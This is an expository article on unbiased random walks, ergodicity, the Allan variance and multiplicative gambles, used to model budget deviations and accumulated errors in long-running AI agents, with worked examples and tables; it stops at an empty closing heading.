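# The unbiased random walk as a model of accumulated error and spending in long-running AI agents

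## The unbiased random walk and two ways of averaging it

An unbiased random walk is a running total of independent random amounts that average zero. The standard illustration is a coin-tossing game in which a player wins one unit on heads and loses one on tails, and the player's balance is the walk. Feller's *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications* (1957) treats the game as a first approximation to many quantities that change under a series of random impulses, such as the energy of a physical particle, a person's wealth and the accumulated learning of a rat.

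The random walk is relevant to AI agents because agents now work for long periods without a break, and their small mistakes and departures from a budget add up. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, and reads the result. A run is one continuous operation of an agent from start to stop. It consists of steps, which can be actions, turns of a conversation or days of simulated business, depending on the case. People who supervise agents often know how they do on average over many runs, but would like to know what to expect from a particular run. If these totals behave like a random walk, the average over many runs is a poor guide to a single run, and it gets poorer as the run gets longer.

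An agent has a spending plan. At each step it spends either one unit more or one unit less than planned, each with probability one half, independently of the other steps. The increment X_i is the change in the measured quantity at step i, here +1 or −1. The running total S_t = X_1 + X_2 + ... + X_t is the amount by which the agent is over plan after t steps, and a negative value means it is under. The derivations below hold for any increments that are independent, average zero and share one variance σ² (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation). For the ±1 agent, σ = 1. Figures labelled "own calculation" are derived from the formulas, not taken from a source.

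### How the running total spreads

Expected values add. Each increment has an expected value of zero, so E[S_t] = 0 at every step, however long the run.

For the variance, square the sum. The square contains t terms of the form X_i² and t(t − 1) cross terms of the form X_i X_j. Each squared term has expected value σ². Each cross term has expected value zero, because for independent increments E[X_i X_j] = E[X_i] E[X_j] = 0. What remains is

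Var(S_t) = σ²t.

Drexel University's *Mean and variance of a random walk* uses the same derivation for steps of fixed size to show that a crowd of walkers spreads out with a width proportional to the square root of the number of steps. The standard deviation is σ√t, so a run a hundred times as long typically ends ten times as far from plan. With σ = 1, the standard deviation is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000.

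The overspends and underspends cancel, but not completely. In 10,000 steps the agent will overspend about 5,000 times, but 5,050 overspends would be quite ordinary. With the other 4,950 steps being underspends, that leaves it 100 units over.

### Averaging over runs and averaging over time

There are two ways to average such a quantity. Someone who manages a thousand agents and looks at all their accounts at the same step computes an ensemble average, the average over many runs at one step. As the number of runs grows, it approaches the expected value. Someone who follows one agent and averages its balance over all its steps computes a time average:

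A_T = (S_1 + S_2 + ... + S_T) / T,

where T is the horizon, the number of steps over which the run is judged.

A quantity is ergodic in the mean if the time average of a single run converges to the ensemble average as the run lengthens. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Ergodicity* gives this definition for processes with a constant mean and distinguishes it from unbiasedness, a weaker property. The time average of such a process is always unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the process mean even over a short run, but it converges to that mean only if its variance shrinks to zero. *Occupation time statistics for non-Markovian random walks* (2024) frames the same test as whether the time average is still a random variable in the long run. For an ergodic observable it is not, because every run gives the same number.

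So the variance of A_T decides the matter. The increment X_1 is part of all T totals, X_2 is part of T − 1 of them, and X_T is part of the last one only. Lo and Wade (2017), in *On the centre of mass of a random walk*, therefore write the time average as a weighted sum of the increments, in which X_i has the weight (T − i + 1)/T. For independent terms the variances add, each multiplied by its squared weight:

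Var(A_T) = (σ²/T²)(1² + 2² + ... + T²) = σ²(T + 1)(2T + 1)/(6T).

The last step uses the formula for the sum of the first T squares, T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6. For large T the result is close to σ²T/3, a third of the variance of the endpoint S_T. Lo and Wade prove that the time average, divided by √T, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/3. *A recipe for irreproducible results* (Peters and Werner, 2017) finds the same factor of one third for Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of the random walk.

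With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the time average is 5.8 at T = 100 and 57.7 at T = 10,000 (own calculation), compared with 10 and 100 for the endpoint. Averaging over the run reduces the spread by about 42%, but the spread still grows with T at the same rate as the endpoint's. A hundred times as many readings therefore make the average ten times less precise, whereas in ordinary measurement they would make it ten times more precise.

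The variance of the time average is finite at every horizon T, but it grows without bound as T increases. Reference works often call this variance divergent, which is easy to misread as infinite. No agent runs forever, so the formula gives a usable figure for any run of known length.

Lo and Wade prove that if the increments have zero mean and finite variance, then with probability one the time average of a single endless run swings to arbitrarily high and low values, comes arbitrarily close to every number in between, and so never converges. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) counts this as one of two ways in which ergodicity can fail. In the other, the time average converges, but to a value different from the expected value. For example, an operator might toss a coin before each run to choose between a wasteful configuration that overspends by one unit at every step and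 a frugal one that underspends by one unit. The average increment over many runs is zero, but within any one run the increment is always +1 or always −1. Peters and Werner call this second kind of failure strong ergodicity breaking, and the random walk's kind weak ergodicity breaking.

### An average that only looks settled

The time average of a random walk can mislead on a chart because it gets smoother as the run goes on, even though the differences between runs keep growing. Each new total enters with a weight of only 1/T, so late in a run no single step can move the average much. Peters and Werner calculate that the mean squared rate of change of the time average falls as 1/(3t), while its variance across runs rises as t/3. For the ±1 agent at step 10,000, the next step typically moves the time average by about 0.006, while the standard deviation of the time average across runs is 57.7,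 ten thousand times as much (own calculation).

Peters and Werner illustrate this with an imaginary researcher who measures a quantity, tracks its time average, and stops once the average has changed little over a recent window. This rule is sensible if a true value exists, but they apply it to simulated Brownian motion, where none does. In all four of the repetitions they plot, the average flattens out and meets the stopping criterion, but at a different value each time. A stricter criterion does not help, because the average's rate of change keeps falling and eventually meets any threshold. The researcher's error estimate is small and honestly computed, but it only measures how steady the average is within one run. Watching the average in one run does not reveal how far away a second run would land.

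For an agent's budget, the equivalent mistake would be to read a flat line labelled "average overspend so far" as the agent's typical overspend. The line mostly reflects luck in the early steps. Because the weights decline from 1 towards 0 over the run, the first half of the steps accounts for seven eighths of the variance of the time average (own calculation).

### The increments settle although the total does not

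The time average of the increments, as distinct from that of the total, is S_T/T, the average overspend per step. Its variance is σ²T/T² = σ²/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows, so the increments are ergodic in the mean. With σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the average overspend per step has a standard deviation of 0.01, while the total overspend has a standard deviation of 100. A dashboard that shows only the average per step will therefore typically look better over time while total spending moves further from plan.

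*A Simple Non-Stationary Mean Ergodic Theorem* (2022) shows that if the variance of the sum of a process's first T values grows more slowly than T², the time average approaches the average of the expected values. For the increments, the variance of the sum is σ²T, which meets this condition. For the running totals, the variance of the sum S_1 + ... + S_T is about σ²T³/3, which does not. Dividing a sum by T divides its variance by T², as Peters and Werner point out, so the variance of the running totals' time average still grows in proportion to T.

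More steps can therefore substitute for more runs when the question is about increments. For example, 100 runs of 100 steps and one run of 10,000 steps both estimate the average departure from plan per step with a standard error of 0.01 (own calculation). This doesn't work for the level of the total, because a single run has only one endpoint, however long it is.

### Why a fair run so often looks over budget

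Averaged over many runs, an unbiased agent is over plan about half the time and under plan the other half, but within a single run, an even split is the least likely outcome.

The relevant result is the arcsine law. For a long run, the probability that the share of time spent above zero is less than x is approximately

(2/π) arcsin √x.

The corresponding density, 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), is U-shaped, lowest at one half and rising steeply towards both ends. Only about 13% of runs are over plan for between 40% and 60% of their steps, while about 41% spend at least nine tenths of their steps on one side (own calculation from the formula). In Feller's more extreme examples, one run in five spends at least about 97.6% of the time on the same side of zero, and one in ten at least about 99.4%. *On the number of positive sums of independent random variables* (Erdös and Kac, 1947) credits Paul Lévy with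 the coin-tossing case and proves that the same limit holds for steps other than ±1, provided they are independent, have mean zero and variance one, and the central limit theorem applies to them.

The long stretches arise because the steps do not depend on how far the total is from plan. If an agent is 50 units over plan at step 2,500, its expected change from then on is zero. It is as likely to move further away as to come back, and a move of 50 units becomes typical only after about another 2,500 steps. Successive totals also share nearly all of their increments, since S_5000 and S_5001 differ by a single step. Five thousand consecutive readings of "over budget" are therefore much weaker evidence that the agent overspends than five thousand independent readings would be.

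The walk rarely crosses zero. The typical number of crossings in T steps grows with √T, so a run a hundred times as long has only about ten times as many. Feller calculates a median of about 0.337√T, or 34 crossings in 10,000 steps, and about one run in six of that length has 10 or fewer. LibreTexts' *Arc Sine Laws* notes that half of all walks never return to zero in their second half. In Feller's example of a game with one coin toss per second for a year, one game in ten has its last tie within the first nine days, and one player then leads for the remaining 356.

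Feller knew readers would doubt this, and included a simulated record of 10,000 tosses. It contains 78 changes of side, far fewer than the trained statisticians he asked had expected. The same record read backwards is an equally valid sample of a fair game, but it has only 8 changes of side and is on one side for 9,930 of the 10,000 steps. About one record in ten would be even more lopsided.

An unbiased agent will often be over plan in every weekly report its supervisor sees. About one unbiased run in five is over plan for at least 90% of its steps (own calculation). The size of the overspend is better evidence of bias than its persistence. At step 10,000, an unbiased agent is more than 150 units over plan with a probability of 0.067, according to Feller's table of the normal approximation, and more than 250 units over with a probability of 0.006.

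### Which figures from many runs are informative

Feller warns against assuming that one long game has the same statistical characteristics as a huge number of games at one instant. Figures from many runs can still be useful for judging one run, depending on the figure.

The expected value of the running total is zero at every step. It would also be zero for an agent that never departed from plan, so it doesn't show how far runs end from zero. Other ensemble quantities do. One is the average distance from zero regardless of direction, E|S_T|, which for large T is close to σ√(2T/π), or about 80 units at T = 10,000 with σ = 1. Others are quantiles, such as the range within which 95% of runs end, and the probability of ending beyond a given limit. All of these change with the horizon, so a figure is meaningful only if its T is given. The values for σ = 1 are as follows (own calculation, by the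 normal approximation; the zero in the last column of the first row is exact).

| Horizon T | Expected value of the total | Standard deviation of the total | Standard deviation of the time average | Average distance from zero | Range holding about 95% of runs | Chance of ending more than 100 over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 5.8 | 8 | −20 to +20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 32 | 18 | 25 | −62 to +62 | below 0.1% |
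| 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 58 | 80 | −196 to +196 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 316 | 183 | 252 | −620 to +620 | 37% |

The last column gives the chance of being past the limit at the end of the run. The chance of having passed it at some point during the run is about twice as large.

An operator who has tested an agent in N independent runs will usually report their mean. The variance of that mean is the variance of one run divided by N, which makes its standard error

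σ√(T/N).

With σ = 1 and T = 10,000 steps, the mean of 100 runs has a standard error of 10, and the mean of 10,000 runs has a standard error of 1. The standard error grows with T, so longer runs require averaging over more runs to get the same precision. Keeping the standard error at 1 takes as many runs as there are steps in each run (own calculation).

The mean of many runs is good for testing the plan. Suppose that 100 runs of 10,000 steps end on average 30 units over. That is three standard errors from zero, which suggests that the plan is too low by about 0.003 units per step, an error too small to detect in a single run. The mean is no good for forecasting the next run, because single runs vary much more than the mean does. If the walk is unbiased, the mean of 100 runs should be zero, give or take 10, but the forecast for run 101 is zero, give or take 100.

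### When the model applies

Everything so far assumes increments that average zero, but most quantities people record about agents don't meet that assumption. Running counts of errors and of tokens, the fragments of text by which language model providers measure and bill usage, can rise but never fall. Because their increments are never negative and sometimes positive, the average increment is positive, and the total has a systematic drift, meaning a non-zero average change per step. An unbiased random walk can describe only a signed quantity, one that can go down as well as up.

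An unbiased random walk can arise in two ways. The first is through errors that can go in either direction. An agent that keeps a stock record may put the day's sales a few items too high or too low, and an error in one direction can offset an earlier error in the other. Mistaken edits to a computer program do not usually offset each other, so a count of them is not an unbiased random walk, however irregularly they occur. The second way is to subtract a forecast from the actual values and track the deviations. These average zero at each step only if the forecast equals the expected value at that step.

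In an invented example (own calculation), an agent uses between 500 and 1,500 tokens per step, with every amount in that range equally likely, so the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation about 289. Over 10,000 steps it is expected to use 10 million tokens. If the forecast is exactly 1,000 per step, the total deviation has a standard deviation of about 28,900 tokens, less than 0.3% of the expected total. This deviation grows with the length of the run but shrinks as a proportion of the total. If the forecast is instead 1% too low, the error of 10 tokens per step adds up to 100,000 tokens, more than three times the standard deviation due to chance, and it overtakes that standard deviation after only about 830 steps. Over T steps, the error from bias grows in proportion to T and the standard deviation due to chance in proportion to √T, so even a slight bias in the forecast will dominate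 in a long enough run. Averaging over the run does not remove the bias. If the average increment is μ, then by a result of Lo and Wade the time average of the total grows like μT/2.

The model also requires steps to be independent and to have a fixed, finite variance, and real agents may violate both requirements. A difficult stretch of work can make several steps in a row expensive. If the dependence between steps fades quickly enough, the variance of the total still grows in proportion to T, but with a larger constant. *A Simple Non-Stationary Mean Ergodic Theorem* shows this for processes with a stable pattern of correlation. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is one half and halves with each further step, the variance is three times what the formula for independent steps gives (own calculation). An agent that checks its account and economises when it is over plan has a restoring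 force, a tendency to move back towards a level that strengthens with distance from it, so its deviations need not keep spreading. Peters and Werner also treat separately increments with outliers so extreme that their variance does not exist. In that case σ√T is undefined, and the time average jumps whenever an outlier arrives.

These conditions can be checked against a log of the run. Utrecht University's *Random walk* recommends subtracting each value of the series from the next and examining the differences. If the differences are uncorrelated over time and have a constant mean and variance, the random walk is a reasonable model. A mean other than zero suggests systematic drift.

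## Atomic clocks and a variance that would not settle

The formulas for the random walk assume independent increments. In the 1960s, timekeepers needed to know whether their clocks' frequency errors were independent, but found that the ordinary variance did not settle on a stable value. They adopted the Allan variance instead, which distinguishes a quantity that scatters around a fixed level from one that wanders. An agent's hourly overspend could do either, and if it wanders, the spread of total spending grows much faster than the square root of time.

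An atomic clock counts the cycles of an oscillator that atoms hold close to a nominal frequency ν₀. Its fractional frequency is y = (ν − ν₀)/ν₀, where ν is the actual frequency. Its time error x is the number of seconds by which it is ahead of ideal time. With readings every τ₀ seconds, and y_k the average fractional frequency between readings k and k + 1,

x_{k+1} = x_k + τ₀y_k.

The time error is therefore the running total of the frequency errors. For an agent, y corresponds to the hourly deviation from budget and x to the total deviation.

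Under white frequency noise, the values of y are independent, so x is a random walk. Under random-walk frequency noise, y is a random walk and x is its running total. Flicker noise has power inversely proportional to the frequency of the fluctuations, so slow fluctuations are stronger than in white noise but weaker than in a random walk.

*Explicit Ensemble Mean Clock Synchronization for Optimal Atomic Time Scale Generation* (Ishizaki, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard clock model that combines white and random-walk frequency noise. Over an interval τ, white noise of strength σ₁ adds σ₁²τ to the variance of the time error, and random-walk noise of strength σ₂ adds σ₂²τ³/3. If an agent's hourly overspend follows the same model with σ₂ a tenth of σ₁, the random walk contributes more than the white noise to the variance of total overspend after about 17 hours (own calculation).

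### More readings, more variance

Before atomic clocks came on the market, timekeepers relied on quartz oscillators, whose long-term random fluctuations resembled flicker noise. *A Historical Perspective on the Development of the Allan Variances* (Allan and Levine, 2016) explains that the total power of flicker noise diverges as one includes ever slower fluctuations. A finite record excludes fluctuations much slower than its own length, so its variance is finite, but a longer record includes slower fluctuations and has a larger variance.

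In 1964 James Barnes, at the US National Bureau of Standards, found a mathematical treatment of flicker noise that avoided the divergence. His colleague David Allan built on it in a master's thesis about how the ordinary variance depends on the way the measurements are made, and published the results in *Statistics of Atomic Frequency Standards* (1966). The expected variance is the same for any number of readings N if the noise is white frequency noise, but Barnes and colleagues had proved that it grows without limit as N increases if the noise is flicker noise.

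Allan (1987), in *Should the Classical Variance Be Used As a Basic Measure*, gives the expected variance of N readings as a multiple of the expected variance of two. The multiple is 1 for white noise, N ln N/(2(N − 1) ln 2) for flicker noise and N/2 for a random walk. If two laboratories measured the same oscillator with flicker noise, the one taking 1,000 readings would on average report a variance 2.7 times that of the one taking 10. If the frequency followed a random walk, the factor would be 100 (own calculation).

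The type of noise also affected how well a clock kept time. In an example from the 1966 paper, Allan considers a rubidium clock with flicker noise and a caesium clock with white noise, both typically off by 0.1 microseconds after a fraction of a day. After a year, the caesium clock would be off by about 3 microseconds and the rubidium clock by about 100.

Barnes solved the problem by using differences between successive readings instead of their distances from the mean, and Allan solved it by fixing N at two. For readings without gaps, the two methods are equivalent, because each y is a difference between two values of x, so the difference between neighbouring values of y is a second difference of x.

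### Why differencing makes the variance converge

To compute the Allan variance, divide the record into adjacent blocks of length τ, average the readings in each block, and take half the mean squared difference between neighbouring averages:

σ_y²(τ) = ½⟨(ȳ_{k+1} − ȳ_k)²⟩.

The angle brackets denote the mean over all neighbouring pairs. The difference between two independent averages has twice the variance of either, and the factor of one half corrects for this. For white noise, the Allan variance therefore equals the ordinary variance of the block averages. Its square root is the Allan deviation, which *Bayesian Frequency Metrology with Optimal Ramsey Interferometry in Optical Atomic Clocks* (2025) still uses to report the stability of optical clocks.

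Suppose that y follows a random walk whose increments have variance σ². The walk keeps spreading, so readings in a longer record typically lie further from their mean. The expected ordinary variance of N readings is σ²(N + 1)/6, or about 17σ² for 100 readings and 1,667σ² for 10,000 (own calculation). Subtracting neighbouring readings cancels the steps they share and leaves a single increment, which has variance σ² anywhere in the record. A longer record therefore provides more samples of the same quantity, and the mean square of the differences converges.

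The subtraction removes most of the slow fluctuations in flicker noise because they hardly change from one block to the next. Riley (2008), in *Handbook of Frequency Stability Analysis*, describes this effect in terms of the noise spectrum. If power is proportional to the frequency of the fluctuations raised to some exponent, differencing adds 2 to that exponent. The exponent for flicker noise goes from −1 to +1, so slow fluctuations no longer dominate.

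Some astronomy papers use the name "Allan variance" for a different plot, which shows the standard deviation of block averages against block size. *Exoplaneteers Keep Calling Plots "Allan Variance" Plots, When They Aren't* (Kipping, 2025) lists 11 such papers published since 2024. Unlike the Allan variance, this plot measures distances from the overall mean, so for a random walk it still depends on the length of the record.

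### The value for averages of m readings

Let each block contain m readings, so that τ = mτ₀. If the readings are independent with variance σ², each block average has variance σ²/m, the difference between two averages has variance 2σ²/m, and the Allan variance is

σ²/m.

If the readings follow a random walk, write the difference between neighbouring averages as the average of m differences, each between a reading in the first block and the reading m places later. Each of these is a sum of m consecutive increments. The first increment in the span appears in one of the sums, the next in two, and so on up to m and back down to one. The increments therefore have the weights 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1, ..., 2/m, 1/m. Adding the squares of the weights gives

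(1/m²)[2(1² + 2² + ... + (m − 1)²) + m²] = (2m² + 1)/(3m).

Multiplying by σ² and halving gives an Allan variance of

σ²(2m² + 1)/(6m),

which is about σ²m/3 for large m. Here σ² is the variance of one increment of the walk, whereas in the independent case it is the variance of one reading.

### Reading the noise from the slope

Averaging over longer blocks thus reduces the Allan variance of independent readings and increases that of a random walk. On a plot with logarithmic scales, each type of noise gives a straight line. Schlossberger and Howe (2019), in *Analysis of powers-of-two calculations of the Allan variance*, give slopes of −1 for white noise, 0 for flicker noise and +1 for a random walk. They recommend doubling the block length each time, because the resulting values overlap least in the fluctuations they measure. But for a walk recorded in separate steps, the slope is only about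 0.6 between m = 1 and m = 2, and reaches 0.97 between m = 4 and m = 8 (own calculation).

| Behaviour of the hourly deviation | Behaviour of the total deviation | Slope of the Allan variance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent around zero | Random walk | −1 |
| Flicker noise | Spreads faster than a random walk | 0 |
| Random walk | Running total of a random walk | +1 |
| Steady systematic drift | Grows with the square of time | +2 |

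In the last row, the hourly deviation rises by a fixed amount D each hour. Neighbouring averages then differ by Dτ, so the Allan variance is D²τ²/2. Allan and Levine point out that values dominated by drift lie very close to the line, while random noise scatters them around it. They advise removing drift before analysing the noise. The Hadamard variance, which Riley recommends for rubidium clocks, cancels a steady drift by taking one more difference.

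A constant hourly overspend doesn't show up in the Allan variance. If an agent spends exactly $10 too much every hour, all the differences are zero and so is the Allan variance, although the total is $240 over after a day. The operator therefore has to look at the average hourly deviation as well. More data will make that average more precise if the slope is −1, but not if it is 0 or +1.

If daily routines make spending follow a smooth 24-hour cycle, the Allan deviation has a hump that peaks at block lengths of about nine hours, and the cycle's effect disappears at exactly 24 hours (own calculation from a formula in Allan and Levine). The rising side of the hump could be mistaken for wandering.

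### Eight hours of two budgets

In this invented example, two agents have hourly budgets, and the figures are dollars over or under budget in each of eight hours.

- Agent A: −2, −1, −2, 0, 1, 3, 2, 3
- Agent B: −1, 1, 3, 2, −2, 3, 0, −2

These are the same eight numbers in a different order, so both agents finish $4 over budget. Both sequences have a mean of 0.5 and an ordinary variance of 30/7, or about 4.29.

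For agent A and one-hour blocks, the seven differences are 1, −1, 2, 1, 2, −1 and 1. Their squares add to 13, and half the mean square is 13/14, or 0.93. The two-hour averages are −1.5, −1, 2 and 2.5, with differences of 0.5, 3 and 0.5, so half the mean square is 9.5/6, or 1.58. The four-hour averages are −1.25 and 2.25, and their single difference of 3.5 gives 6.13. The same steps for agent B complete the table (own calculation).

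| Block length | Allan variance, agent A | Allan variance, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.93 | 4.50 |
| 2 hours | 1.58 | 2.08 |
| 4 hours | 6.13 | 1.13 |

Agent B's values roughly halve with each doubling, as they should for independent readings. Agent A's rise, which points to wandering.

In the 1987 paper, Allan suggests a quicker test, which is to divide the ordinary variance by the Allan variance of the single readings. For independent readings the ratio should be 1, within about 100/√N per cent, which is 35% for eight readings. For a random walk the expected ratio is about (N + 1)/3, here 3 (own calculation). That formula applies to single readings, not to the averages of a continuous walk that clocks provide. Agent B's ratio is 0.95 and agent A's is 4.6.

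Schlossberger and Howe also prove an identity that helps check the arithmetic. If the record length is a power of two and each block belongs to only one pair, the Allan variances at all the doubling block lengths add up to twice the ordinary variance, computed with N in the denominator. The terms are 1.25, 0.125 and 6.125 for agent A, and 4.25, 2.125 and 1.125 for agent B. Both sets add up to 7.5 (own calculation). Reordering the readings changes only how this total is divided between short and long blocks.

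If agent B's deviations are independent, the best estimate for each of the next eight hours is the mean, $0.50, for a total of $4. If agent A's deviations follow a random walk, the best estimate for each hour is the latest value, $3, for a total of $24 (own calculation).

### How much data a slope needs

Eight readings are too few to give reliable slopes. The four-hour value comes from a single difference, and Allan and Levine warn that such values are often too small. If the difference is normally distributed, the estimate is less than a tenth of the true value about a quarter of the time (own calculation).

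Ten differences are a reasonable minimum for the longest block. If they were independent, the estimate would fall between 0.39 and 1.83 times the true value in 90% of records. Over block lengths from 1 to 16 hours, an error of that size shifts the slope by between −0.34 and +0.22, so slopes of −1, 0 and +1 remain distinguishable. Ten differences require 11 blocks of 16 hours, or 176 hourly readings, which take a little over a week (own calculation). Riley recommends overlapping blocks, which start at every reading and give a more precise estimate from the same record. Logging every minute instead of every hour does not help with the longest blocks, because a week still contains the same number of them.

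Even very long records run into this limit. *Identification of Clock Ensemble Noise Parameters Using Differential Measurement Analysis* (2026) simulated four hydrogen masers, a type of atomic clock, with a reading every five seconds for a year. The uncertainty for the reference clock was still wide at averaging times above 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). The causes were the limited length of the record, that clock's very weak random-walk noise, and the assumption that it had no drift.

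A record that is too short can also give a clear but misleading slope. In the 1987 paper, Allan reports that the Bureau's clocks showed white frequency noise for averaging times up to several days and random-walk noise beyond that. A two-day test would have found only the white noise. Similarly, an agent's errors may look independent over a weekend but wander over a month.

Allan also applied the method to standard voltage cells, which laboratories keep as references for the volt. For one cell, the ratio of ordinary to Allan variance over 22 weekly readings was 2.0 ± 0.2, which fits flicker noise and rules out independent errors. The results for gauge blocks, used as standards of length, were less conclusive, mainly because the measurements were unevenly spaced. Agent logs could easily have the same problem, since one step may take a second and the next an hour.

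### A trusted reference and a constant task

Timekeepers normally test a clock against a better one, so that nearly all of the measured difference comes from the clock under test. The provider's bill can serve as the reference for an agent's spending, but there is often no comparable reference for the agent's accumulated mistakes, because someone would have to know the correct state of the work at every measurement. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) makes the related point that without a measured baseline, one cannot judge whether an intervention reduced a language model's variability or merely captured noise.

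When no better clock is available, timekeepers can compare three similar ones in pairs. *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance* (2018) gives the formula for the variance of clock A:

σ_A² = ½(σ_AB² + σ_CA² − σ_BC²),

where σ_AB² is the Allan variance of the difference between A and B. Suppose that three agents keep the same stock record and the variances of their differences are 5 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. The formula gives 1 for A and 4 each for B and C (own calculation).

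The formula requires independent errors. *SimpleClock* (2026) shows that if all three clocks share an error, it cancels in every pairwise difference, and each estimate is too low by the variance of the shared part. Detecting such an error requires comparison with an outside time standard. Similarly, three copies of one language model may well misread an ambiguous invoice in the same way, and their records would then agree perfectly.

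The other condition is that the noise stays the same throughout the record. Riley assumes this for clocks and advises splitting the record where the assumption fails. It will often fail for agents, because a new task can change both the level and the scatter of spending. A single jump in level is enough to make the Allan variance rise as it does for a random walk. If the hourly deviation rises by h once in N readings and is otherwise constant, one of the N/m − 1 differences between neighbouring blocks equals h and the rest are zero. The Allan variance is then about h²m/(2N), with a slope of +1 (own calculation, for a jump at a block boundary). Agent A's figures also fit this explanation. Its average was −1.25 in the first four hours and 2.25 in the last four, so it may have moved to a task that required more spending halfway through.

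Allan and Levine mention a dynamic Allan variance, which is computed separately for consecutive stretches of the record and can detect jumps and changes in the strength of the noise. But splitting the record leaves few readings in each stretch. If an agent changes task every day, each task has 24 hourly readings, which are enough for ten differences only at block lengths of up to two hours (own calculation).

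## A gamble whose average grows while almost every player loses

In the walks described so far, the size of an increment does not depend on the running total. But when an agent reinvests everything it has, for example by trading with its whole balance, its gains and losses are proportional to that balance. The mean balance over many runs can then rise while nearly every run loses money.

The usual example is a repeated coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average factor per toss is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so 100 tosses multiply mean wealth by 1.05^100, or about 131. The median player gets 50 heads and 50 tails. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so 100 tosses multiply median wealth by 0.9^50, or about 0.005. A player who starts with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,150 and a median wealth of 52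 cents. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) uses this gamble to criticise decision theory, and *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to show how the same problem affects machine learning.

Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 such players. After 100 tosses, 86% had lost money, the median wealth was $0.52 and the mean was $22,303. Even with this many players, the simulated mean is far from the expected value. More than half of the expected wealth belongs to players who get at least 71 heads, but only about one player in 62,000 gets that many (own calculation), so a sample of 10,000 usually contains none.

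### The logarithm of wealth is a random walk

Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a running total:

ln W_T = ln W_0 + X_1 + X_2 + ... + X_T,

where W_T is wealth after T tosses and each X_i is either ln 1.5 = +0.405 or ln 0.6 = −0.511. These increments are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.458, but they average −0.053 instead of zero. The logarithm of wealth is therefore a random walk with a negative systematic drift. The drift overtakes the standard deviation due to chance after about 76 tosses, and after 1,000 tosses only about one player in 7,000 is ahead (own calculation).

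The average of the increments converges to −0.053 in every run, a loss of about 5% per toss, while the mean over all players gains 5% per toss. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) gives the general rule for geometric Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of such a gamble. The mean grows at a rate μ, but a single run grows in the long term at μ − σ²/2, where σ measures the size of the proportional fluctuations, so larger fluctuations slow every run's growth even if they leave the mean unchanged.

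A player can reduce the fluctuations by staking only part of the wealth at each toss. With a stake of F, the two factors become 1 + 0.5F and 1 − 0.4F (own calculation):

| Stake | Mean after 100 tosses | Median after 100 tosses | Average change in the logarithm per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | × 3.5 | × 1.9 | +0.006 |
| 50% | × 11.8 | × 1 | 0 |
| 75% | × 39.7 | × 0.15 | −0.019 |
| 100% | × 131 | × 0.005 | −0.053 |

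Staking everything gives the highest mean, while staking 25% gives the highest median. The Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising long-run growth, also gives a stake of 25%.

### Two different failures under one name

At a stake of 50%, a win multiplies wealth by 1.25 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. These factors cancel exactly, so the logarithm of wealth is an unbiased random walk with steps of ±0.223. The mean and median changes in the logarithm are both zero, and the mean leaves out only how far apart the players end up. In dollars, the mean is also far from the typical result. It is nearly twelve times the median, which equals the starting wealth, because a player can gain many times that amount but can lose no more than all of it.

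The term "non-ergodic" covers both cases. Peters and Gell-Mann show this by repeating the same gamble additively, so that a player who starts with $1 wins 50 cents or loses 40 cents on each toss, however rich or poor the player has become. As with the agent's budget, the changes in wealth are ergodic, but wealth itself is not. Even so, the mean describes the typical player well. Collins simulated the additive game with a starting wealth of $100 and changes of +$50 and −$40. After 100 tosses, the mean was $602, the median was $600, and 87% of players had gained. Collins calls this game ergodic, which is true only of the changes. More than half of the players dropped below zero at some point, so the final figures would be misleading for anyone who has to stop when they run out of money.

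*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) gives the unbiased random walk as an example of non-ergodic rewards because the total reward has unbounded variance. But the paper defines ergodicity in terms of the average reward per step, which converges to zero for this walk, so only the running total is non-ergodic.

### A learning algorithm plays the gamble

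In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the expected total reward. In their 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues used a common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train a program to choose the stake at every toss. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the trained program 100 times, each time for 1,000 tosses with a starting sum of 100 units. The median final sum was 0.00025 units and the mean was 115. When they ran it a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000, because the larger sample included some of the rare big winners.

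A constant stake of about 69% would give the same median (own calculation). So PPO staked more than 50%, the level above which wealth shrinks in the long run, but less than the full stake that maximises expected value.

Baumann and colleagues then trained PPO again with the change in the logarithm of wealth as its reward. This time the median was 5,645 and the mean 15,883. A player who always staked 25% would have a median of about 49,800 (own calculation), so PPO had learned a winning strategy but not the best one. Some training runs got stuck on never betting.

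The 2026 paper adds an example in which a single event ends the run, as bankruptcy does in a simulated business. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where someone permanently wrecks the robot on average once in 100 trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher average, about 89 points per trip compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and a less than 1% chance of surviving 500 (own calculation).

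In the robot example, the 89 points are an average for a robot that is still working, so they leave out the deliveries that a wrecked robot never makes. With these included, the expected total for n trips on the direct route is 8,910(1 − 0.99^n) points, and the safe route overtakes it on the 23rd trip. When the routes are compared over equal time instead of equal numbers of trips, the safe route overtakes after about 1,900 time steps (own calculation). An expected value over a long enough horizon would therefore have favoured the safe route, whereas in the coin toss a longer horizon only makes the full stake look better.

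### The remedies and what they require

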